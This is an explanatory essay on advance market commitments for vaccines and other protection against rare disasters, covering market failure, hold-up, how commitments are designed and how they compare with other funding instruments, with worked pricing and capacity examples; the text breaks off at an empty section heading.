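# Advance market commitments for rare catastrophic risks, and the case of South Korea's COVID-19 tests

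## Why markets supply too little protection against rare disasters

An advance market commitment is, roughly, a promise to buy a product that nobody yet makes, at least not in quantity. Economists began to press for such promises around 2000 for vaccines against malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, and sponsors have since tried them on other products. The case for them is that, for some products, firms can expect to earn so much less than the product is worth to society that they do not invest, even though everyone would be better off if they did. This gap between earnings and social value tends to be especially wide when people need the product only in a rare disaster, as with spare vaccine factories for the next pandemic.

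### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm can keep a plant ready to make a protective product for $50 million a year. Each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster in which people need the product. If the disaster comes, the firm earns $1 billion, and society as a whole, including the firm, gains $20 billion in lives saved and economic losses avoided.

The firm's expected revenue is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year. The plant costs $50 million, so nobody builds it. Its expected value to society is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million a year, which is eight times the cost.

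In its first decade, the firm would probably do worse than the averages suggest. The chance that ten years pass without a disaster is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the firm would probably spend $500 million in that time and sell nothing. The average wait for a disaster is fifty years, over which the firm would spend $2.5 billion to make $1 billion in sales. To break even, it would have to earn $2.5 billion from the disaster, only an eighth of what society gains.

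The yearly chance of a severe pandemic is about 2%. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites forecasts of two or three pandemics a century that are at least as bad as COVID-19.

### Why firms capture so little of the value

Most of the people who benefit from protection do not pay for it. Someone who takes a vaccine also protects the people they would otherwise have infected, and helps keep workplaces and schools open. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Glennerster and colleagues point out that the person taking the vaccine is unlikely to pay for these wider benefits, so the manufacturer earns no revenue from them.

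Demand is also close to zero until the disaster arrives. Even for common diseases, people pay more readily for treatment than for prevention. Kremer (2001), in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, suggests that this is partly because the benefit of a vaccine is hard to see, because many people who go without it never fall ill. No one buys vaccines for a disease that has not yet appeared, so the owner of a spare plant has good reason to close it or use it for something else. After COVID-19 the Development Innovation Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, warned that the world might lose valuable capacity for making mRNA vaccines in this way. Manufacturers can lower the cost of keeping spare capacity by storing equipment for extra production lines at existing factories, or by taking turns making routine vaccines so that spare lines stay in working order, but they still need someone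 to pay for it.

A firm could in principle recover decades of upkeep by charging a very high price during the disaster, but governments and public opinion rarely allow that price. Glennerster and colleagues note that people may find it repugnant for a company to profit from a pandemic, and that political pressure limits what governments can pay. A firm that charged only enough to recover fifty years of upkeep would still look like a profiteer.

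COVID-19 vaccines sold for far less than their estimated value to society. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) reports prices of $4 to $60 a course (all the doses one person needs), and estimates that each course of annual production capacity was worth about $6,200 to society. These figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a production line can operate for more than a year, but adjusting for that would not close a gap of a hundredfold or more.

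Raising the price would not solve the whole problem, because a fixed price gives a firm little reason to hurry. A manufacturer that sells a billion courses at $40 earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or in a year, but delivering them in a month takes twelve times the capacity. Competition gives firms some reason to hurry, since a fast firm can take sales from a slow one. Athey and colleagues think this incentive may be weak in a pandemic, when the whole industry is short of supply.

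### Hold-up

Firms also have to worry about hold-up, which is a buyer's power to force the price down once the supplier has spent money it cannot recover. Kremer calls this problem "time consistency" in the case of vaccines. Developing a vaccine costs a great deal, while making further doses usually costs little. Before the work begins, a sensible government would agree to a price that covers both. Once the firm has paid for the research, however, it does better to sell at any price above its manufacturing cost than not to sell at all. The government can push the price down towards that cost because it is typically the largest purchaser, regulates the product and decides how far patents protect it. It may do this even if it initially meant to pay the full price, because the lower price has become the best bargain available. Firms foresee this and do not invest, so the government ends up without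 a vaccine for which it would have paid in full.

Kremer's estimate for malaria shows how large the resulting shortfall can be. He considered a hypothetical vaccine that was 80% effective and would reach about 42 million young children and pregnant women a year. At the time, the World Bank rated health spending in poor countries as highly cost-effective if it bought a year of healthy life for under $100. By that standard, the vaccine would have been worth buying at $41 a person, but past prices suggested that a developer would probably get no more than $2. Hold-up explains only part of this gap, since the countries concerned are poor and each can leave the others to pay for research. But the gap exists even though malaria kills people every year and demand is therefore steady, and rarity makes the problem worse.

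The best-known case of a price being forced down in an emergency is Cipro, an antibiotic that the German company Bayer sold as a treatment for anthrax. In October 2001, during the anthrax attacks in the United States, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said he would ask Congress for power to waive Bayer's patent unless the company cut its price. Canada had briefly made a similar threat, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Bayer then agreed to sell the US government 100 million tablets at 95 cents each. The government had previously paid a discounted price of $1.77, according to the US health department's announcement of the deal (HHS 2001). Bayer also agreed to keep replacing the government's stock with fresh tablets, which the department valued at a further 30%.

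The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because an order of 100 million tablets might have earned a discount without any threat. Bayer had also developed Cipro for a much wider market than anthrax, so it could recover its costs from other sales. A firm whose product is useful only in an attack has no such sales. Project BioShield, a US programme enacted in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to encourage vaccines and drugs against terrorist threats. Under its original rules, officials could decide whether to buy, how much and at what price. Some companies that had spent millions on development were left without a customer, according to Scientific American's *Dangling a Carrot for Vaccines*.

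In the hypothetical example, a firm that thought the government would halve its price would expect $10 million a year instead of $20 million. The firm would use the lower figure when deciding whether to build, years before any disaster.

### Why governments also underprepare

A government could pay for the plant, spending $50 million a year for an expected benefit of $400 million. Few public programmes offer as much, but several features of politics discourage governments from doing this.

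Legislatures generally approve spending a year at a time, so the plant would need new funding in every budget, in competition with hospitals and schools that people use now. In most decades, its defenders would have no disaster to point to. Even averting a disaster might not help them, because voters cannot observe how bad it would have been without the preparation.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in American counties with the votes those counties cast in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet the paper estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. It suggests several reasons for the voting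 pattern, including that relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness mostly funds shared goods such as flood protection, and that the benefits of preparedness may arrive after the president who funded it has left office.

Voters may still support preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), reports that the public is more interested in funding preparedness than legislators assume. Both findings can be true, because people may favour preparedness when someone raises the subject but fail to notice, when they vote, whether their government has done any. If so, politicians who publicised the spending might get more credit for it than they expect.

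According to Athey and colleagues, officials fear seeming to hand money to large drug companies, backing projects that fail, and paying for products that go unused when a pandemic fades. An unused stockpile embarrasses the official who bought it, but people notice a missing one only if disaster strikes, quite possibly in someone else's term. Interest also wanes as an emergency recedes. Bertozzi, Fan and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect" in pandemic policy and find that it has persisted since COVID-19.

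Countries are also tempted to let others pay for research, because every country can benefit from a discovery without leaving less for the rest. Kremer observes that a large country such as the United States knows that refusing to pay may cut off future research. A small country such as Uganda can assume that its own decision makes no difference, but if every African country reasons this way, there is little incentive to develop a malaria vaccine. Athey and colleagues suggest that even some rich countries may have held back during the 2020 crisis while they waited to see which international body would take charge.

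Free-riding explains underinvestment in factories less well than underinvestment in research, because a plant busy with one country's order cannot fill another's at the same time, and the country that paid for it can insist on going first. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated that a worldwide programme to build vaccine capacity in advance, costing $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year thereafter, would have an expected net gain of more than $500 billion. The United States would gain over $60 billion from its own programme, even if no other country joined in. These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of how often pandemics occur. If the estimates are roughly right, national self-interest should be enough to get capacity built, and domestic politics is more of an obstacle than rivalry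 between states.

### Push and pull funding

A government or foundation can pay for protection against rare disasters in two ways. Push funding, usually a research grant, pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding, such as a prize or a promise to purchase, pays only for a result. The choice between them depends largely on what the funder knows.

With push funding, the funder has to judge which projects deserve money and then check that the recipients spend it well. Both are difficult because researchers know more about their prospects than the funder does and have a strong incentive to sound optimistic. Economists call the first problem adverse selection, in which weak projects apply as readily as strong ones, and the second moral hazard, in which a recipient whose costs are covered has less reason to economise or to abandon a failing line of work.

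In an extreme case that Kremer recounts, the US Agency for International Development backed three teams seeking a malaria vaccine in the 1980s. In 1984 it announced a breakthrough and said a vaccine should be ready within five years, but by 1986 it had spent more than $60 million with little progress. Its project director had pushed two of the grants through despite damning outside reviews, and the lead scientists on both were later indicted for theft. Kremer acknowledges that many push programmes succeed, and considers grants better for basic research, where the aim is to share findings quickly and nobody can specify them in advance.

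With pull funding, the funder does not have to choose among scientists but must be able to describe the product in advance. Kremer gives the example of the Post-it Note, which no one could have offered a reward for because no one could have specified it before it existed. Vaccines are easier to specify because regulators already test whether they are safe and effective, but Kremer says writing the eligibility rules is still far from trivial.

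The funder must also set a price without knowing each firm's costs or chances of success. If it offers every firm a price high enough to attract the least promising one it wants, it will overpay the others. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with a programme for five COVID-19 vaccines. Reimbursing the firms for all their capacity would cost $50 billion. Reimbursing 85% and letting the firms recover the rest through a bonus on successful vaccines would cost an expected $53.2 billion. They prefer the second option, although it is more expensive, because firms that risk some of their own money have a reason to drop hopeless projects and keep costs down.

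Under pull funding, the firm bears the risk that its product will not work, and the funder bears the risk that a working product will be worth less than expected. The second risk is large for rare disasters, so the funder may have to pay a regular fee for readiness as well as a price for each unit.

A purchase promise is a form of pull funding in which the sponsor commits, before firms invest, to buy a product that meets a stated description on stated terms. It gives firms a market they would otherwise lack, and it commits the buyer not to force down the price after they have invested. Kremer stresses in *New Vaccine Markets II* that this works only if firms believe the sponsor will keep its promise once they have spent the money.

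## What an advance market commitment is and what it is not

Proposals to promise vaccine purchases in advance began with HIV. According to Kremer, the World Health Organization discussed a purchase programme for an HIV vaccine in 1996, and a coalition coordinated by the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative argued for one at the G8 summit in Denver in 1997. By 2000 two larger schemes were under discussion. The US administration wanted a tax credit that would add a dollar to each dollar of sales of new vaccines against diseases such as malaria, up to $1 billion over ten years. The president of the World Bank wanted a $1 billion fund to lend poor countries money to buy such vaccines.

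Kremer's papers from that time deal largely with how to write a promise that the sponsor could not easily escape. He proposed fixing the rules on eligibility and price in advance, leaving disputes to independent adjudicators, and asking each recipient country to pay a small share. After ten years of sales at a good price, the firm would license its vaccine to manufacturers in developing countries. In their book *Strong Medicine* (2004), Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster proposed that donors top up the price of a new vaccine on condition that the firm sold it at close to production cost, according to *Advance Market Commitments* by Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020).

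The Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005) turned this bargain into draft contract terms. The Center, a Washington think tank, had set up a working group of economists, lawyers and public health specialists in 2003. The group's main example was a malaria vaccine. Firms would receive $15 for each of the first 200 million treatments, $14 from the sponsors and $1 from the country using the vaccine, for a total of $3 billion. After that, they would have to keep supplying it for about $1 per treatment. In June 2005 the finance ministers of the G7 countries agreed that the mechanism was potentially powerful, according to the Center's page *Advance Market Commitment*. Donors first used it for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, for which they pledged $1.5 billion in 2007.

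### The parts of a commitment

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a legally binding promise to pay a stated price, or a stated top-up, for each unit of a product that meets a specification. Any supplier can claim the payment until the sponsor has spent a fixed sum. An independent judge decides which products qualify. Suppliers that take the money must afterwards keep selling at a low price, called the tail price.

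The specification is the written test that a product must pass. The Center for Global Development group wanted it to describe results and leave the method to the firms. A malaria specification might set a minimum period of protection against severe disease, but not the stage of the parasite's life at which the vaccine should attack it. The test can still be too loose or too strict. Kremer imagines a malaria vaccine that protects people briefly but interferes with the immunity they would otherwise build up. It might only postpone deaths, yet under a loose specification the sponsor would have to buy it, and researchers would have a reason to develop it. An overly strict test can be just as harmful. If the sponsor demanded 90% protection against every strain, a firm might abandon a vaccine that would give 99% protection against most strains and 85% against the rest. Kremer and colleagues point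 out that when products are already close to market, firms may also lobby for a specification that fits their own product and shuts out their rivals.

One reason to use a top-up is that no specification can cover everything. Under a top-up, the sponsor pays only when someone else chooses to buy the product and contributes some of their own money. A vaccine that needed ten precisely timed doses might satisfy a regulator and suit the US military, but it would be of little use to most people in poor countries. If health ministries have to contribute even $1 a treatment, they have a reason to refuse it. Without that co-payment, a sponsor could owe $3 billion for a vaccine that nobody wanted. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, describe the co-payment as a sort of "kill switch" for products that meet the specification but give people little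 benefit.

The co-payment is an imperfect test. Another donor may pay it for the country, or the seller may offer the ministry a bribe or a discount on another drug. Kremer suggested giving each country its own account within the fund, so that a country that bought a poor vaccine would use up money it could have saved for a better one. A large co-payment would make the test stricter but would also keep the vaccine from countries that could not afford it. The test matters most for products that are far from finished, because when a product is nearly finished, the sponsor already knows much of what it is buying.

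The ceiling on the fund limits what the sponsor can owe. Without one, the sponsor would subsidise the product indefinitely, which donors' budget rules typically forbid. But with a ceiling, a sole supplier can eventually collect the whole fund with a small factory. A larger factory would collect it sooner, but if the unspent fund earns interest for the eventual recipient, the firm loses nothing by waiting. Kremer and colleagues show that in this case a plain top-up gives a monopolist no additional reason to build capacity. Their remedy is to tie a firm's share of the fund to the quantity it commits to supply each year, and the pneumococcal contracts included a rule of this kind.

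The tail price protects buyers after the fund runs out. Without it, a firm with a monopoly could raise its price once countries had built the vaccine into their health programmes, and countries that foresaw this might never adopt it. The Center for Global Development draft would make a supplier that stopped selling at the tail price pay damages or license its technology to others. Barder, Kremer and Williams (2006) argue that an AMC can reward research by paying a high price first and spread the benefits by securing a low price for later, although people often treat these aims as competing.

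Somebody also has to decide whether a product meets the specification. The sponsor is a poor choice, because once the firm has paid for its research, the sponsor can save money by finding fault with the result. The working group proposed an independent committee with its own budget, whose members would include vaccine scientists, lawyers and people who had worked in the industry. The committee could relax the specification for a useful product that narrowly missed it, but could not normally make it stricter. It could cancel the commitment if the need largely disappeared, for example because better insecticides had cut malaria by more than half. To stop sponsors from using this as an excuse not to pay, cancellation would need perhaps a three-quarters vote, and firms could challenge it in court. Kremer compares the adjudicators to central bankers, whom governments appoint for long terms to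 protect them from political pressure.

An advance market commitment is open to any firm whose product qualifies, so the sponsor does not have to choose a supplier at the start by judging each firm's prospects, as it would when awarding grants. In the draft contracts, any firm could sign an initial agreement that imposed very few obligations. If its product later qualified, the firm would have the right to sign a second contract and sell at the guaranteed price.

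Designers disagree about how easily later products should qualify for the promised payments once one product has succeeded. Kremer and Glennerster wanted to concentrate the reward on a single supplier, because the first vaccine against a disease is worth far more than the second. The sponsors of the pneumococcal vaccine preferred several suppliers, to keep prices down and avoid supply interruptions. The Center for Global Development group proposed a compromise in which a later product would qualify if it was better than the first in some respect or arrived within about a year. It also allowed sponsors to sign directly with named suppliers when a product was almost ready. Such a contract may keep the two-stage price, but it is closer to an advance purchase agreement if other firms cannot join.

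The promise is worth investing in because it is legally enforceable. Kremer notes that American courts have treated publicly advertised contests as binding contracts, and have generally accepted the decisions of independent judges unless they acted in bad faith. He concluded that a sponsor with enough money does not need to place it in escrow, a locked account reserved for one purpose. This is compatible with a model by Kremer and colleagues in which the money does sit in escrow. Under their basic design, firms would have no incentive to invest if the donor could spend the money on something else, but they add that a firm's right to sue over any diversion of the money would work as well as escrow. If a government announces that it intends to buy but has no contract, firms have neither escrow nor a right to sue.

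A sponsor could leave out the tail price and still have an AMC, for instance where competition between suppliers would keep the price low anyway. But if the sponsor chose its suppliers privately, or kept the right to set the price later, the arrangement would not be an AMC.

### Technical risk and demand risk

A firm that invests in a new product faces two main risks. The technical risk is that the product will not work or will not qualify. The demand risk is that it will work but buyers will want less of it than the firm expected. An AMC leaves the technical risk with the supplier, since a failed product earns nothing.

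A top-up without a guaranteed quantity also leaves the supplier with the demand risk. If countries buy no vaccine, the supplier receives none of the sponsor's $14 a treatment. The Center for Global Development group chose this arrangement because, in its view, firms can influence how useful their product is and should therefore bear the risk that nobody wants it. It thought sponsors should bear the risk that aid budgets shrink or that large buyers force the price down. A promise to buy a set quantity from each firm would also require the sponsor to pay for the old vaccine even if a better one came along.

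The two-stage price reduces the supplier's demand risk because the firm earns most of its money on the early sales. The group calculated that even in a pessimistic case, where countries took 15 years to fully adopt the malaria vaccine, the developer would still earn $2.7 billion in present value (what future income is worth today). But this calculation assumes that malaria is a constant threat, so only the speed of adoption is uncertain.

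The arrangement works much worse for a disaster that may not happen. In the invented example of the spare plant, a top-up that doubled the firm's revenue in a disaster would raise its expected revenue from $20 million to $40 million a year. That is still less than the plant's upkeep, and the firm would still earn nothing in most decades.

A sponsor can instead promise to buy a total quantity at a fixed price from whichever firms qualify, without saying how much each will sell. In *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* (2022), Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi distinguish this from the pneumococcal type of AMC, which subsidises a market but leaves firms exposed to uncertain demand, and which they consider less relevant to pandemics. A guaranteed total would protect suppliers as a group, although each could still lose sales to the others. Some researchers had proposed such a guarantee for pandemic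 vaccines, but no sponsor had adopted one when Thornton and colleagues wrote.

### How other instruments divide the risks

An advance purchase agreement is a contract with one named supplier for a fixed quantity, signed before the product is approved or made at scale. The buyer generally has to pay even if it no longer needs the product, so it takes on the demand risk. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, UNICEF signed such agreements with several developers of rapid tests, using $10 million from the US Agency for International Development. Three tests from two manufacturers passed the required checks, and UNICEF committed to buying about 1.2 million of them over three years. The epidemic had faded by then, and Thornton and colleagues report that no major outbreak had since created lasting demand for the tests.

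People often confuse AMCs with advance purchase agreements, partly because an open competition can end in contracts with named firms. In 1996 the British government announced that it would seek bids for a vaccine against meningitis C. Three companies responded, and the government eventually bought about 10 million doses from one, 5 million from another and 3 million from the third. Under an advance purchase agreement, the buyer decides which firms to deal with, whereas under an AMC a firm can enter without the buyer's approval and gains a right to the agreed terms by meeting the specification.

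The US government's orders for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 were advance purchase agreements by this test, although the Effective Altruism Forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* counts them as an AMC. Pfizer's contract, for example, promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine was licensed or received an emergency use authorization, which is temporary permission to use a product before normal approval. Another firm with an equally good vaccine would have had no claim under that contract.

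A prize pays for an achievement, whether or not anyone uses it. The British government, for example, offered £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. Prizes suit problems whose solution is easy to recognise, but a winning entry can meet the rules and still have little practical use, and the winner has no duty to supply it cheaply. Some prizes resemble an AMC. In the 1990s, 24 American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator and paid the winner, Whirlpool, for each one it sold. Payment therefore depended on consumers buying the refrigerator, as it would under a top-up, but only one firm could receive it.

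In a stockpile purchase, a government buys finished goods and stores them. If it orders only after the product exists, the supplier has to develop the product without knowing whether anyone will buy it. Project BioShield left suppliers in a similar position because it set no price in advance. The Center for Global Development group interviewed drug and biotechnology companies about the law and found support for its aim of creating a market, but also a widespread feeling that it did not go far enough.

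Some health services buy antibiotics by subscription, paying the manufacturer a fixed yearly fee for access to a drug, however much of it doctors prescribe. England's National Health Service began doing this in 2022. Ordinary sales of a new antibiotic earn little because doctors use it sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. The fee removes the manufacturer's demand risk for as long as the contract lasts. In this respect a subscription resembles a capacity reservation, a regular fee for keeping a factory ready.

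A priority review voucher rewards the developer of a drug for a neglected disease with a faster regulatory review of a different drug. The developer can use the voucher for one of its own drugs or sell it to another company. The voucher's value depends on the market for the other drug, so a firm can profit from it without selling much of the drug that earned it.

Assurance contracts address a different problem, which is that each potential funder hopes the others will pay. Contributors make pledges that bind only if the total reaches a set threshold. Several governments could use an assurance contract to raise the money for an AMC, but they would need to write the terms for suppliers separately.

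| Instrument | Who receives the money | For what | When | Who bears the technical risk | Who bears the demand risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC with a top-up | Any qualifying supplier | Each unit that an eligible buyer chooses to purchase | At each sale, until the fund runs out | Supplier | Mostly the supplier |
| AMC with a guaranteed total | Any qualifying supplier | Units up to the promised total | On delivery | Supplier | Sponsor for the total; each supplier for its own share |
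| Advance purchase agreement | One named supplier | A fixed quantity | On delivery, sometimes partly in advance | Supplier, or both sides if the buyer pays in advance | Buyer |
| Prize | The winner | Meeting a stated goal | Once, on success | Competitors | Sponsor, for the prize money |
| Stockpile purchase | The supplier that wins the order | Finished goods for storage | Usually on delivery | Supplier, if it develops the product before the order | Supplier before the order; government afterwards |
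| Antibiotic subscription | Manufacturer of an approved drug | Access, whatever the amount used | Every year | Manufacturer | Health service, during the contract |
| Priority review voucher | Developer, which receives a voucher instead of money | Approval of a drug for a listed disease | Once, on approval | Developer | Developer, for the drug's own sales |
| Assurance contract | Whoever provides the shared good | Providing it | After pledges reach the threshold | Depends on the supply contract | Contributors, once the threshold is met |

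### Two borderline cases

COVAX was an international programme for buying COVID-19 vaccines, mainly a way for donors to pay for them on behalf of poorer countries. The part that served those countries was called the COVAX AMC. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that had run the pneumococcal commitment, offered manufacturers guaranteed volumes before their vaccines were licensed. These guarantees reduced demand risk only for the firms that held them. A company without a contract could not claim a published top-up by producing a qualifying vaccine. Thornton and colleagues therefore classify the COVAX AMC as a group of advance purchase agreements rather than a true AMC. They say it got the name partly because important donors knew the term from the pneumococcal vaccine and already had a budget line for "an AMC". The distinction affects who loses when demand falls. Under a top-up, donors would have owed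 nothing for doses that countries declined, whereas a buyer with purchase agreements can be left with the unwanted doses.

Frontier is a fund that the payments company Stripe and several other firms launched in 2022 to buy carbon removal, meaning the extraction of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Its founders pledged $925 million, hoping that the prospect of customers would draw entrepreneurs and investors into the field. The pledge has the purpose of an AMC and a fixed sum behind it, but Frontier selects its suppliers and agrees a price with each, so a company cannot earn the money just by meeting a published standard. Its pre-purchases pay young companies up front for small amounts of removal that they may never deliver, so Frontier bears much of the technical risk, as it would with a grant. It also signs larger contracts that pay an agreed price per tonne on delivery, which are advance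 purchase agreements. Frontier is best described as a public pledge to spend a fixed sum through a mixture of purchase agreements and something close to push funding.

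## How the terms of a commitment are calculated

A firm will invest in response to a commitment if it expects to earn at least as much as it spends. Suppose it pays for research first and, if the research succeeds, builds a factory and sells the product at the promised price. It will go ahead if

p[Q(P − c) − K] ≥ I

Here I is the cost of the research and p is the chance that it succeeds. Q is the number of units the firm expects to sell, P is the price it receives per unit, including any top-up, and c is the cost of making each unit. K is the cost of the factory. The square brackets contain the profit on a successful product before subtracting research costs. The firm multiplies this profit by p because it pays for the research whether or not it succeeds, but earns the profit only if it does.

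The lowest price that satisfies the condition is

P = c + (K + I/p)/Q

### A worked price

Suppose a hypothetical product costs $200 million to research and has a 25% chance of success. The factory costs $150 million, each unit costs $2 to make, and the firm expects to sell 100 million units. At these odds, a firm pays for four attempts, on average, to get one success, so a successful product has to earn back $800 million for research. The factory raises the total to $950 million, or $9.50 a unit. With the $2 production cost, the price has to be at least $11.50.

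If the countries using the product pay $2 a unit, the top-up is $9.50 and the sponsor needs a fund of $950 million. Once the fund runs out, a tail price of $2 covers only the cost of production.

This price is almost six times the production cost, yet the firm only breaks even. The price depends more on the chance of success than on the production cost. It would rise to $13.50 if each unit cost $4 to make, and to $19.50 if the chance of success were halved. A sponsor that estimates the production cost accurately could therefore still offer far too little if it overestimates the chance of success.

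Investors also expect a return while they wait. Suppose capital costs 10% a year, and the factory spending and the sales come five years after the research. By then the firm needs to recover $200 million × 1.1^5, or about $322 million, for each attempt. Dividing by 0.25 and adding the cost of the factory gives about $1.44 billion, and the price rises to about $16.40.

With this delay, every extra $10 million of research cost adds about $64 million to what a successful product must earn. The multiple can be much larger for real drugs. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) estimates that to make a newly discovered drug worth $10 million more to its developer, a purchase commitment would have to grow by about $109 million for drugs that treat immune conditions and $469 million for cardiovascular drugs.

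In an emergency the firm may have to build the factory before it knows whether the product works. It then loses K as well as I if the product fails, and the condition becomes pQ(P − c) ≥ I + K. If we ignore the five-year delay, the price in the example rises from $11.50 to $16. The sponsor pays the extra $4.50 a unit to have the factory ready when the research ends.

### When several firms share the fund

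Each firm expects to sell less if others may also succeed. Suppose that four firms do the research, each with an independent 25% chance, and that the successful ones divide the sales equally and build factories to match. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%. Together the firms spend $800 million on research, and they can recover it only in that 68% of cases, so the fund has to cover about $1.17 billion of research costs instead of $800 million. The price rises to about $15.20. For n firms the formula is

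P = c + [K + nI/(1 − (1 − p)^n)]/Q

Buyers and sponsor together can expect to pay about $1.04 billion for four firms, compared with $290 million for one. The chance of getting a product rises from 25% to 68%, but each additional firm adds less to this chance than the one before. In the example, a single firm is worth having if the product is worth more than $1.15 billion, and a fourth only if it is worth more than about $2.2 billion.

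Firms also have to guess how many rivals they will face. At $11.50, a firm that expects no rivals breaks even, but one that expects a single rival would spend $200 million on research and earn $175 million on average. All the firms might stay out because each expects another to enter, or several might enter by mistake and lose money.

A shared fund has the advantage that the sponsor can set aside less money. If the sponsor promised each of the four firms a separate $800 million prize for successful research, it would have to set aside $3.2 billion in case all four succeeded. A single pot of $1.17 billion, divided equally among the successful firms, would give each firm the same expected reward. Sayed and Snyder (2026) show in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* that an equally divided pot requires a sponsor to raise the least money of any form of pull funding.

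### Why a plain top-up may not increase capacity

The investment condition treats the size of the factory as fixed, but in practice the firm chooses the size and may have to bargain over the price after building it. The design model by Kremer and colleagues includes both steps. A donor announces its terms, the firm invests, and the two then bargain over how much the donor will buy for a poor country and at what price. Either side can refuse to trade, so they split the gains in a fixed proportion that depends on their bargaining power.

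In a hypothetical example, a donor values the first dose each year at $10, and the value of an additional dose falls by $1 for every 20 million doses. A dose costs $2 to make, and the capacity to make one dose a year costs $3 a year to finance. If the donor owned the factory, it would expand capacity to 100 million doses a year, the point at which the last dose is worth the $5 it costs.

If an independent firm owns the factory and receives half the gains from trade, it pays the whole $3 for each extra dose of capacity but receives only half the difference between the dose's value and its $2 production cost. It therefore stops expanding when the last dose is worth $8, at 40 million doses a year. In general, the firm builds as though capacity cost κ/β instead of κ, where κ is the yearly cost of capacity for one dose and β is the firm's share of the gains. This underinvestment is called the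 hold-up problem, and it gets worse as β falls.

A plain top-up from a fixed fund does not close the gap, because a firm with a small factory can still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. In the model, the top-up raises the firm's profit by βF, where F is the size of the fund, however large the factory is. The firm therefore still builds for 40 million doses.

This result depends on the fund earning interest at the rate the firm could earn elsewhere, and on that interest staying in the fund. If the interest goes to someone outside the bargaining, waiting costs the firm money, so it has some reason to build a larger factory. Real funds often grow more slowly than the return a drug company expects on its capital, so a plain top-up probably does increase capacity somewhat. When Kremer and colleagues extend the model to several firms with equal bargaining power, the plain top-up still adds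 nothing to capacity, though they allow that competition might increase it if rival firms race to claim the money.

Their first remedy is the supply commitment, the rule mentioned earlier that ties a firm's share of the fund to the quantity it commits to supply. A firm that commits to half the sponsor's yearly target can collect only half the fund, however long it waits.

If interest is 10% a year, the donor's best supply commitment in the hypothetical example has a target of 67 million doses and a fund of about $890 million. The donor doesn't set the target at 100 million because it has to pay the same rate on all the capacity, including capacity for the 40 million doses that the firm would have built anyway.

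An all-or-nothing contract, which economists call a forcing contract, avoids that expense by paying only if the firm supplies the full target. The donor can set the target at 100 million doses and offer just enough to leave the firm as well off as if it refused. In the invented case, this takes a $900 million fund, hardly more than the supply commitment.

| Terms | Fund | Doses a year | Firm's profit |
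|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | None | 40 million | $200 million |
| Plain top-up | $900 million | 40 million | $650 million |
| Supply commitment | $890 million | 67 million | $556 million |
| All-or-nothing contract | $900 million | 100 million | $200 million |

The profits are present values after subtracting the cost of capacity. In the model, the all-or-nothing contract is the best available, but the sponsor has to know how much capacity is worth building and how much the firm must be paid to build it. If the target is too high for the payment offered, the firm will refuse the contract and act as it would have without a commitment. Under a supply commitment, it could still meet part of the target and collect part of the fund. Kremer and colleagues think that Pfizer's 2020 vaccine contract with the US government resembled an all-or-nothing contract.

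A sponsor could also pay directly for the factory, but the firm might build a poor one and abandon it, or put it to another use after collecting the money. Paying for doses avoids this because the firm has to produce them to earn the subsidy.

Some terms that seem helpful can reduce capacity. One proposal for the pneumococcal commitment would have let firms sell up to a set quantity on the stated terms without the buyer's consent. The model suggests that this guarantee could reduce capacity if the top-up is temporary and the firm is a weak bargainer. The buyer would receive doses even if talks broke down, so it would have less to lose by holding out for a low price. The same guarantee would produce the ideal amount of capacity if it were attached to a permanent subsidy at the right rate.

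### Why research needs different terms

A firm either undertakes a research project or does not, and its decision depends on whether the total reward is large enough. A plain top-up can therefore pay for research even when it does not increase capacity. Suppose the vaccine in the invented case does not exist yet and would cost $500 million to develop. Without a commitment, the firm expects only $200 million from making and selling it, so it does not begin. A plain top-up needs a fund of $600 million to cover the $300 million shortfall, because the buyer recovers half of the fund in the bargaining. With that fund, the firm develops the vaccine but still builds capacity for only 40 million doses a year.

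When a product is far from finished, the sponsor mainly needs to offer enough money. The payout formula matters more when the product is nearly ready, because most of the research money has already been spent. The pneumococcal vaccine was nearly ready, so the commitment's economic advisers replaced the original plain top-up with a supply commitment. A sponsor that wants both research and ample capacity can combine a supply commitment with a larger fund.

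The firm's information advantage also differs between the two kinds of product. By the time a vaccine is nearly ready, its maker has worked out how to produce it and knows the cost much better than any outsider. Years earlier, neither side knows the cost. Kremer and colleagues show that a commitment to a distant product can cost the sponsor less overall, even though it has to cover research, because the firm has no private knowledge of its production costs to exploit. But this part of their model assumes that research always succeeds. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers may know much more than the sponsor about whether an early idea will work, and can exploit that knowledge instead.

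Politicians may prefer products close to market regardless of the economics, because products further from market may succeed only after they have left office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick successes and others for distant goals.

### The risk of paying too much

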